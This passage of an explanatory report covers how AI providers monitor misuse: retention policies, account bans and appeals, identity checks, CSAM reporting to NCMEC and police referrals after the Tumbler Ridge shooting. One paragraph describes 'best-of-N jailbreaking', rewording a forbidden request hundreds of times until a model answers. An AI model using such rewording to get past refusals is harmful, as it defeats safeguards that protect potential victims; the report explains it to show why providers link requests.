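| Claude Fable and Mythos for businesses | All prompts and outputs, unless the customer has an exemption | 30 days, longer if flagged |
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | Prompts and outputs | Usually up to 30 days |
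| OpenAI's API, zero data retention | Only images flagged as possible CSAM | Not stated |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Prompts that need investigation, for customers on standard terms | Up to 90 days |

Consumer chatbots usually let providers see further back in a user's history than other products do, because users want their old conversations saved. When a Claude user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days, but it can keep a flagged chat for much longer. Someone who asks for help with a fraud in March and again in November might therefore leave a record linking the two requests.

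Providers often keep shorter records of business use, or none. Under a "zero data retention" contract, a provider keeps no copy of the content after processing a request. OpenAI approves such customers individually and makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules. By default, Google Cloud exempts large customers with a negotiated master agreement from its usual logging of suspicious prompts to Gemini.

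When a cloud company resells models, its logging can vary by model. Google Cloud keeps a log of every prompt and response for up to 30 days when customers use Claude Fable or OpenAI's newer models, unless the model's developer approves an exemption. Google could therefore log all of a large bank's exchanges with Claude Fable but none with most versions of Gemini. Google and Anthropic also give conflicting accounts of who receives the Claude records. Google Cloud tells Fable 5 customers that they must share the data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud.

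Without records, a provider can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives and block harmful ones, but it can't easily connect requests to each other. Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker rewords one forbidden request hundreds of times until the model answers it. Each variation may look like an ordinary borderline question, but anyone who sees them together will recognise an attack. Anthropic makes the same argument about espionage and extortion campaigns.

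For this reason, Anthropic began on 9 June 2026 to require 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, including for businesses with zero-retention contracts. Many banks and hospitals found this hard to accept. OpenAI responded in August with a competing design, Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its software will look for patterns across interactions the customer stores, while its staff see only an alert's category and severity.

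Two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by 23 November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

OpenAI receives a limited signal and can use it to decide whether to act against the customer, whereas Anthropic's system sends flags to the customer's own staff. Anthropic's approach should work well against a rogue employee or a thief with stolen passwords, and Anthropic names stolen credentials as a main concern. It offers much less protection if the customer's management is behind the misuse, unless Anthropic has another way to find out.

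Zero retention also has exceptions. If OpenAI's scanner flags an image as possible CSAM, OpenAI keeps it for manual review regardless of the contract. After giving written notice, OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for a specific model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read the content that classifiers flag.

Some consumer services keep no logs for any user. The Swiss company Proton launched its chatbot Lumo in 2025 with a promise not to log conversations. Such a service can still train its model to refuse requests and filter them as they come in. But if it keeps its promise, it has no past conversations to review after a complaint and little evidence to give the police. If it also lets people use it without an account, it has no account to ban when they break the rules.

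### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes its ban totals every six months. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
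| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the jump or break down the bans by type of violation. The cause could be more users, more fake accounts, better detection, stricter enforcement, or all of these.

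The grounds on which Anthropic reports acting against accounts may have changed too. In its figures for early 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy. Six months later, Anthropic (2026) added violations of its terms of service and of its policy on supported regions, which excludes mainland China. A programmer in Shanghai who uses Claude to fix a website can therefore lose his account without asking for anything harmful. 钛媒体's *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude bans from a Chinese business site, describes a user in China who had prepared for a ban over his location. After more than a year, Anthropic banned him because its system had classified him as under 18.

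Software probably made most of the decisions behind the 11.4 million bans in six months. If employees had spent five minutes on each, the work would have taken about 900 people working full time for the whole period.

The figures on appeals give only a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. A low success rate is what one would expect if most of the bans were right, though 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an angry article in a Chinese technology outlet, took it as proof that appeals are nearly useless. The 42,000 reversals suggest at least that many mistakes. If the people who never appealed had been wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. The real number is probably lower, because people with a legitimate use for their account have more reason to appeal than people who run fake accounts in bulk. It could still be far above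 42,000, since some innocent users will have given up and reviewers may have rejected some good appeals.

The total number of banned accounts also doesn't measure how many people misused Claude or how badly. One person may have hundreds of accounts, and a ban for a false birth date counts the same as a ban for planning a bombing. Like a count of reports, the total depends on how much misuse the company detects, so a rise in bans doesn't necessarily mean a rise in misuse.

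In the filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). 钛媒体 puts that share at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. Much of it may have come from otherwise ordinary customers in unsupported countries. Still, this revenue gives the company a large financial reason to enforce its rules slowly, and Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could reduce its growth.

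### Repeat accounts and identity checks

A ban achieves little if the user can open another account within minutes. The shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first. Organised groups do this on a much larger scale. Miller (2026) reported in *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models* that Anthropic had accused three Chinese AI companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, other technical data about the traffic, and shared infrastructure.

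Such clues are less useful when people hide them carefully, so some providers ask for proof of identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to verify their identity to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. They need a passport, driving licence or other official photo document, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. The checks cover only some uses, so most people can presumably still open an account without verification.

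According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Anthropic may still ban an account after verifying the user's identity, for repeated violations among other reasons. Another company, Yoti, runs separate age checks, and Anthropic keeps a suspected minor's account disabled until the user passes one.

Identity checks make repeat accounts harder to open, since a banned user then needs another person's face and documents. A criminal group can buy those or pay someone to lend them, but a lone teenager or an impulsive abuser will find that harder. The checks also burden other users, and TechRadar reported that some worried about what would happen to their documents. Anthropic says its contractor, Persona, holds the images and can use them only for verification and fraud prevention. Anthropic can look at them when needed, such as during an appeal, but says it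 doesn't copy them or train models on them.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and businesses paste in confidential contracts. Monitoring means a stranger might read some of this. In the earlier hypothetical, reviewers would read about 100 innocent conversations for every dangerous one with a single classifier, and about two with the second check. Human review protects users from unjust bans but exposes their conversations. Better classifiers would reduce both the unjust bans and the exposure.

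Providers limit who can read customers' conversations. At Anthropic, no employee can read business customers' stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in particular circumstances, such as when software flags one, and every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Microsoft's reviewers must use secured computers and get a manager's approval for each flagged item they request. For models that run in the European Economic Area, Microsoft uses only reviewers located there. These are sensible precautions against curious or dishonest employees, but customers mostly have to trust that the companies follow them.

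Access limits don't satisfy critics who object to keeping the records at all. Popular AI (2026) argued in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a mandatory copy to the customer's own cloud still leaves a copy. That's right, and it matters because a stored conversation can leak, or a court can order its owner to hand it over, and deleting the conversation greatly reduces both risks.

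The consultancy Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raised a related worry about governments, pointing out that Anthropic's retention period matches a 30-day period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release. The match is weak evidence that the government can access conversations, because the order, as Forrester describes it, concerns the models themselves. Government access through ordinary legal process is a more realistic concern, and Anthropic says it keeps data beyond 30 days when the law requires it.

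Large companies can also get more privacy than individual users. A company can negotiate zero retention, keep its own encryption keys or have its own staff review the flags, while someone who uses a chatbot at home usually accepts the standard terms. Large companies do have compliance departments that can monitor their employees, and they often owe their clients a legal duty of confidentiality. But a patient who describes her symptoms to a consumer chatbot may need confidentiality just as much as one whose hospital uses the same model under a zero-retention contract.

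## Reporting of child sexual abuse material

Providers mostly decide for themselves whether to report the misuse they find. The main exception is CSAM, which US law requires them to report to NCMEC when they know about it. Counts of these reports can mislead badly, even though they look more comparable than other figures on AI misuse because all the reports go to one place. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, and more than a million of them were false alarms from Amazon.

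### What US law requires

Section 2258A of title 18, the U.S. federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires an online provider to report an apparent CSAM offence to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible" after it has "actual knowledge" of the facts. If someone only seems to be planning such an offence, reporting is optional.

In May 2024, the REPORT Act began requiring providers to also report child sex trafficking and the enticement of children into sexual activity. It also raised the maximum fines for providers that knowingly fail to report. For companies with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first failure and from $300,000 to $1 million for later ones. For smaller companies, the maximums are now $600,000 and $850,000. Providers must also preserve reported material for a year, up from 90 days, which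 gives investigators more time to request it.

Providers don't have to monitor users or scan content for child sexual abuse material, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a plain-language summary of the law. A company that never scans can therefore lawfully report very little.

The law also leaves the contents of a report to the provider's "sole discretion", a phrase Congress added in 2018. A company can therefore comply by filing a report with no name, location or picture. In *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, Shehan (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of NCMEC that companies are also not required to remove the content after they report it.

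The number of reports can change sharply when the legal duty to report changes. Few platforms reported child sex trafficking while reporting was voluntary. Platforms filed 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year after the REPORT Act made reporting mandatory. Shehan attributes the increase to the Act, a much more plausible explanation than a twelvefold rise in trafficking within two years.

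### How a report reaches the police

NCMEC is a private nonprofit, so it does not make arrests. When a report comes in, its software compares the files with those its analysts have already labelled. This lets the analysts focus on new material, recording the type of abuse and the child's approximate age. NCMEC then tries to work out where the offence took place and makes the report available to the police there.

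In the United States, NCMEC often sends reports to one of the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which specialise in these cases. But American companies have users around the world, and 77% of the reports in 2025 concerned people abroad, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC sends reports to police in 170 countries and territories. If it can't tell which country or state a report belongs to, it makes the report available to US federal agencies, which may have little information to work with.

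NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives the police enough to act on, which usually means user details, the imagery and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if it lacks such details or concerns a widely shared picture that companies have already reported many times. In 2025, NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, perhaps because some reports went to more than one country.

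A report that includes the detected files can lead to an arrest within hours. In February 2026, a company sent NCMEC apparently new images of an infant boy's abuse. Data embedded in the files pointed to a possible address in Louisiana, and investigators there identified the boy and arrested the offender within five hours of NCMEC's referral. If the company had reported only that it had detected CSAM, NCMEC would have had no files to examine.

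### What the 2025 figures count

NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, the first year it tracked them, and 67,000 in 2024. It has published two very different totals for 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), an early summary from March, gave more than 1.5 million, including 1.1 million from Amazon AI Services, the account Amazon uses to report what it finds in AI training data. A later NCMEC page, *Generative AI (GAI)*, gives "more than 400,000".

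The later page doesn't explain the drop, but 1.5 million minus Amazon's 1.1 million leaves about 400,000, and Amazon has since retracted nearly all of its reports. The lower total is the better one to use. NCMEC breaks it down as follows:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 | Did AI make an illegal image? |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM that a company found in training data | Over 12,000 | Not as far as the category shows |
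| A user who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 | Yes |
| A user who uploaded a file and typed prompts to try to generate CSAM | Over 30,000 | Not necessarily |
| A user who used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no text prompts included | Over 145,000 | Not necessarily |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | Over 3,000 | Not necessarily |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | Over 200,000 | Unknown |

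About half of the reports are in the last row, so nobody outside the reporting companies knows what role AI played in them. In March, NCMEC put this group at 133,000. Its categories then added up to about 330,000, which was about 70,000 less than the total excluding Amazon's reports. The new figure closes that gap.

NCMEC also counts more than 182,000 reports about offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. This is the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 reports. Only the 7,000, about 4% of the total, definitely involve a finished AI-generated image or video.

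The 145,000 make up about 80% of the sum, and it's unclear what many of these users were trying to do. NCMEC's phrase "without text prompts included" could mean that the user typed no instructions or that the company left them out of its report. Someone who uploads an abuse photograph to a chatbot may want to alter it or get a description of it. Either way, the user has apparently committed a crime by possessing the photograph, and the report may help the police catch them. But such a report is weak evidence that AI is creating new abuse images.

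The earlier example, in which a man uploads an ordinary photo of a fifteen-year-old and asks for a sexual version, could fall into several rows. The case counts among the 30,000 if the tool refuses and its provider reports the attempt, and among the 7,000 if the tool makes the picture. If the provider ticks the box for AI and writes nothing else, the case counts among the 200,000.

None of these rows is a count of victims. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) makes this point about the same total, which the child-safety institute Childlight had cited that November. The number of known victims is much smaller, but the harm is serious. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM whom investigators identified in 2024 and 2025. Many of the offenders were people in the child's life.

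### How the press and politicians misread Amazon's reports

In July 2025, *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in the first half of the year, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 2025 reports. The headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* says that the press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated. An NCMEC blog post that autumn called the increase alarming without explaining what the reports contained.

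In January 2026, Bloomberg's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) gave the explanation. Amazon had been checking the data it collected to train its AI models against fingerprints of known CSAM. It told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the reports in the supposed surge therefore did not involve AI-generated images. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon's volume was "really an outlier".

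Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC and AI companies about such reports a year earlier, wrote to NCMEC the day the story appeared. Her main complaint was that the reporting form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox. According to NCMEC's technical instructions, ticking it meant a file was believed to contain AI-generated content, but companies also ticked it for known CSAM in training data, text requests and attempts to upload illegal pictures. These reports looked the same unless the company explained the difference in a free-text field. Pfefferkorn wanted a form that let companies state exactly how AI was involved in each case.

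NCMEC replied that it was early in a multi-year overhaul that would allow clearer reports. But it argued that a better form would help only if companies filled it in. It said Amazon had sent neither the files nor their fingerprints. "They choose not to give detail," it wrote. NCMEC also said it had learned only the previous week that many of the reports were false positives.

Pfefferkorn accepted that Amazon deserved much of the blame but asked why NCMEC hadn't found out sooner. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024, about 84 a day, and more than 2,000 a day in early 2025. That jump should have prompted an urgent phone call, but it isn't publicly known whether NCMEC made one. NCMEC could at least have told the public that it didn't know what the reports meant.

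Even without Amazon's 1.1 million reports, however, AI-linked reports rose about sixfold, from 67,000 in 2024 to more than 400,000 in 2025. Pfefferkorn's conclusion that there "never was a massive increase" is therefore too strong if it is meant to cover all AI-linked reports. It is unknown how much of the increase came from new AI-generated images, because so many of the reports don't give enough information.

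The reports were even less useful than they had seemed in January. Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Amazon about them in April 2026. Amazon (2026) answered that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 detections from 2025 and confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM. The other 99.6% were false positives, not CSAM of any kind, AI-generated or otherwise, and Amazon retracted them.

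Amazon deliberately set its scanner to be over-inclusive. A company using perceptual hash matching has to choose how similar two images' hashes must be to count as a match, and a looser setting matches more innocent pictures. Amazon didn't tell Grassley how many files it had scanned, but if it scanned 10 billion and wrongly matched 1 in 10,000, it would have had a million false matches.

Human reviewers could have caught these mistakes before Amazon sent the reports. Amazon says reviewers verify hash matches on Amazon Photos, its picture-storage service. It did not do the same for its training data until after the inquiry. Amazon had little legal reason to do so earlier, since the fines are for failing to report, and the false alarms did it little harm until they became public.

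Amazon's scans were still worth doing because they kept thousands of real abuse images out of its models. The law did not require the scans, and some companies may scan less if they conclude from this episode that scanning brings bad publicity.

### How providers' totals compare

Several AI providers' totals are public because the companies publish them or NCMEC gave them to Grassley. The table adds OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) and for 2026 from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. It also adds NCMEC's company figures from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

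| Provider | Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2025 | Not given | 613 |
| xAI | All of 2025 | Over 135,000 | Not given |
| xAI | 1 January–22 April 2026 | Over 127,000 | Not given |
| Invoke AI | All of 2025 | 2,838 | Not given |
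| Amazon AI Services | All of 2025 | 1,098,047, of which 4,376 confirmed | Not given |

OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, but the number of pieces of content in them rose only 23-fold. Each report covered 3.4 pieces of content on average in 2024 and about one a year later. More users, new image features and better detection could all have contributed to the 23-fold rise, but OpenAI's figures don't separate these causes.

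OpenAI's reports average about one piece of content each, which is slightly odd because the company advises other developers to bundle reports by user or incident. Perhaps most of its incidents involve a single file. In both 2025 and 2026, OpenAI also filed a few hundred more reports than it counted pieces of content, so some reports must have contained no content that it counted.

OpenAI reported about 120 times as many pieces of content as Anthropic did in the first half of 2025. That ratio is a poor measure of relative misuse because ChatGPT has far more users and can generate images, and because the companies describe different kinds of detection. OpenAI says it reports both uploads and requests, and uses classifiers to find new material. In its child-safety figures, Anthropic mentions only hash matching, which detects known child sexual abuse material that users upload to its own services.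 Anthropic also has classifiers for child exploitation, but its published total of 613 pieces doesn't show how many, if any, came from them.

xAI's total is striking because its chatbot Grok has a much smaller audience than ChatGPT. In less than four months of 2026, xAI filed about as many reports as OpenAI did in six. Some of this probably reflects real misuse, since people were using Grok to undress real women and children around the start of the year. Some may also reflect how xAI counts. Fernández (2026), who handles government affairs for xAI in the Americas, told Grassley that by 10 January the company had resubmitted its reports on 28,255 users with more information. If those users account for all 135,000 reports from 2025, as NCMEC's description suggests, xAI filed nearly five reports per user.

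The chat platform Discord promised Grassley that it would combine its reports into 12-hour batches to avoid duplicates, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*. That change alone could lower Discord's total considerably.

Smaller AI companies file far fewer reports. Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software, filed 2,838 in 2025. Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbots of Character.AI, filed at least 100, the minimum for being named on NCMEC's list. All these totals are much smaller than those of the big social networks. Meta filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025, about half of all the reports NCMEC received. Its total is so high mostly because billions of people send each other pictures on its services.

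More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but only a little over 300 filed a report in 2025. Some of the rest may have had nothing to report, and others may not have looked. Companies that never registered are even harder to assess. In June 2026, US Senator Ossoff (2026) of Georgia, who co-sponsored the REPORT Act, asked NCMEC which companies had failed to register even after NCMEC contacted them, and which of those companies had AI products that appeared in other companies' reports. The answer to the second question would show misuse that the AI providers themselves did not report. He also asked NCMEC to define "generative AI nexus", a category it had begun counting three years earlier.

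### Whether the police can use the reports

A company can file thousands of reports that are too incomplete to act on. In 2025, more than 10% of the industry's reports didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to determine where the offence took place. NCMEC named twelve companies that left out this information in more than half their reports. Four of them, Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI (the legal name of xAI), reported on AI products or training data. The others included the dating app Grindr and the video-call company Zoom, so the problem isn't limited to AI.

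The reasons differ by company. None of Amazon's 1.1 million reports had a usable location, and in most cases there was no suspect to locate, because the files came from the public web. NCMEC instead needed the web address of each picture so that it could ask the host to remove it. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company had deliberately designed its system not to keep information about the content or the user. None of Invoke AI's 2,838 reports had a usable location either.

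xAI did have users to identify, but at first more than 90% of its reports gave too little information about them to act on. The company and NCMEC tell the story somewhat differently. Fernández writes that xAI promptly arranged a meeting when NCMEC raised the problem in late 2025. NCMEC told Grassley that it met xAI's staff but then had to take the matter to X Corp., the related company behind the social network X, before xAI resubmitted its old reports. Both accounts agree that xAI resubmitted them with better information. Its new reports include names, email addresses and phone numbers where it has them, as well as IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection and can help to locate it.

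Companies also rarely label files as AI-generated. NCMEC's staff put this label on more than 158,000 images and videos that arrived between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies labelled just over 11,000 in the same period, about one for every 14 that NCMEC identified. The label matters because police have to decide quickly whether a picture shows a child who may be suffering abuse now. If they mistake an AI-generated picture for a photograph, they may spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist. But police can't ignore a picture just because it is AI-generated, since it can still depict a real child who needs help.

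NCMEC blames the companies for this gap, which is only partly fair. The form had no option to mark a file as AI-generated until October 2023, nine months into the period. A social network or storage service also may not know how a user made a picture, though the company whose model produced it should. NCMEC's figure is probably too low, since its analysts can miss realistic fakes.

By the spring of 2026, NCMEC had seen significant improvements from Amazon AI Services, Grindr and xAI. In August it told Grassley that all eight companies he had questioned had improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports them, and it sends the files with their names and web addresses. xAI includes the prompts in reports about image generation. A prompt can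 show whether a user wanted to alter a picture of a child, which NCMEC often couldn't tell from 2025 reports.

Grassley's committee credits his inquiry with these changes. That is plausible for Amazon, which finished its review of a million old reports two weeks after he wrote to it. It is less plausible for xAI, whose main correction was complete by 10 January, three months before Grassley's letter. NCMEC's complaints, and perhaps the public anger over Grok that month, probably did more to prompt that correction. Meta (2026) did not accept the criticism and told Grassley it was disappointed with how NCMEC had described its reporting.

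Better reports can also make abuse appear to rise. *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI* (2026), published by the senator's office, lists how many reports about AI-generated CSAM NCMEC passed to Georgia's state investigators: 14 in 2023, 105 in 2024, 202 in 2025, and 448 in the first three months of 2026. Ossoff's office presented this as a 3,100% increase and a sign of growing danger to children. The danger may well have grown, but NCMEC can send a report to Georgia only if it knows the offence took place there, and xAI began supplying locations for tens of thousands of users just as that quarter started. Some of the 448 reports may therefore concern offences that NCMEC had already heard about in 2025 but could not place in any state.

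## Reporting threats of violence to the police

A US provider that knows of an apparent CSAM offence must report it, but a provider that learns of a planned shooting may choose not to. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user after its software flagged the account, but decided not to tell the police. Eight months later, the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI now has a lower threshold for referring users to the police, and Anthropic has made at least one such referral, but each company still decides for itself when a conversation is alarming enough to report.

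### What the law allows

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law, generally stops companies that carry or store people's messages from giving the contents to the government without a legal order. But section 2702 of title 18 lets a company disclose messages to a government body in an emergency, if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Congress wrote the Act with email and data storage in mind, so how it applies to conversations with a chatbot is debatable. If it doesn't apply, AI companies have more freedom to disclose them.

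The exception protects a company that warns the police but does not penalize one that stays silent. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) says chatbot companies lack clear obligations to report planned violence, while social networks face established standards under laws such as Section 230. It is right about chatbots but wrong about Section 230, which mostly shields platforms from liability for what their users post and does not require them to report threats.

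There is also no clearing house like NCMEC for threats, so a company that finds a frightening conversation has to identify the right police force itself, perhaps in a country where it has no office. Threats are harder to judge than abuse images, too. An abuse image is illegal in itself, so a reviewer can often decide from the file alone, but a sentence about shooting people at work could be a plan, a bad joke or an unwanted thought that horrifies the person who typed it.

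### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account for human reviewers. They decided that the user had broken the rules, but chose not to tell the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI closed the account.

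O'Leary's letter doesn't describe what the user had written, so readers can't check that decision. Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the perpetrator relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack. If so, either the reviewers misjudged the first account or much of the planning happened where they weren't looking.

After the shooting in February 2026, when the perpetrator's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second ChatGPT account, which it then shared with the police. OpenAI's existing system for spotting banned users who return had missed this one. The ban had therefore closed one account without alerting the police, and OpenAI could no longer see what the user did next.

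Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, as the ministers had asked, and work with the government on OpenAI's criteria for referring cases to the police. The company also promised to improve its detection of returning users, especially the most dangerous ones, and to periodically reassess the scores at which its software flags possible violence. It would direct distressed users to helplines in their country or region.

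O'Leary acknowledged in the letter that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police "if it were discovered today", under criteria that it had begun refining with outside experts "several months ago". At least part of that work came before the shooting, so OpenAI may already have had a standard that the June account met while the case was closed. O'Leary doesn't say whether anyone reviewed old bans again when the criteria changed. This would have taken fairly little work, since reviewers had already identified the violent cases and only needed to recheck those they had decided not to refer.

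In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out that OpenAI's post on community safety, published four days after the apology, did not mention Tumbler Ridge. Families of the victims have sued the company and allege that ChatGPT was complicit in their children's injuries or deaths, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). In May, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI employees had also raised alarms about the company's failures to report violence.

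### From planning to risk

Before the shooting, OpenAI had told the public that it could refer users to the police. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, software at the time flagged users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and a reviewer who saw an imminent threat could report it to the police.

OpenAI's current rule still requires the danger to be imminent and credible, but reviewers now look for evidence of risk instead of evidence of planning, as they did in June 2025. OpenAI says a case can meet the rule even if the user doesn't spell out the target, means and timing of an attack.

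Suppose one user writes that he will shoot his manager at a particular warehouse on Friday with his uncle's rifle. He has named a target, a time and a weapon, so either standard would cover him if the reviewer believed him. Another user spends weeks describing his hatred of his old school. He admires past attackers and says that people will soon be sorry, but he names no date or weapon. A reviewer would probably have banned him without calling the police under the old standard, but could call them under the new one.

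The second user is a much harder case, because the reviewer has to infer that the danger is imminent from the user's mood and from how the conversations have changed. Reviewers will agree less often on whether a person seems close to violence than on whether a message contains a date. OpenAI sensibly has mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases, but it hasn't published examples of cases that do and don't meet its threshold for reporting.

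A lower threshold also can't help when reviewers miss a case that would have met the higher one. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California lawsuit in which a woman alleges this happened with her stalker. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI deactivated the man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and a human team reviewed it the next day. The account included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats that named the people he was targeting. The woman says OpenAI warned none of them and let him keep using ChatGPT. If these allegations are accurate, the reviewers had the names of specific targets, so the failure was not caused by the missing details that troubled OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge.

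### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, listed what was missing from the announcement:

- the countries and agencies that received the referrals
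- how many concerned threats to specific people
- how many led to arrests or charges
- the figure for any earlier quarter
- the number of users or conversations behind the total

The total averages a little over two police referrals a day. O'Leary put ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, so OpenAI reported roughly one user in a million, or fewer, over the quarter. In the first half of 2026 it filed about 63,000 CyberTipline reports of child abuse material a quarter, some 300 for every police referral. That ratio is a poor measure of how common the two kinds of misuse are, because the law requires the child abuse reports but not the police referrals, and hash matching can find known pictures automatically.

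Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new criteria had much effect. If the company made 20 referrals in the same quarter of 2025, its practice has changed dramatically, but if it made 180, little has changed. Even a tenfold rise wouldn't show how many of the additional people were dangerous. Arrests would be a useful but imperfect guide, because police can arrest a harmless person, and a visit from an officer might stop an attack without any arrest.

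OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim of a positive difference. One, from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC, was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. Investigators say he spent about two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody. A release order of 13 August requires him to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son.

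Those dates put the start of his detention at about 20 June. OpenAI must have made the referral before then, so the case can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. The case may still be a good example of what referrals can do, but it isn't evidence about the figure OpenAI used it to support.

The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the objection is strong. A message such as "then I would wait until he was asleep" means something very different if the chatbot had just asked what a character in a story would do next. The replies might also show that the man was serious, or that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI has an interest in whether it did, since a reply that helped plan a murder could become evidence against the company. A provider that reports a user should therefore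 send the whole conversation, and a court should be wary of evidence that includes only one side.

The other link led to a report about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. This may be the same case described in OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents. According to that entry, a man repeatedly typed detailed plans to kill and sexually assault his ex-girlfriend and attack her family. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and police arrested him.

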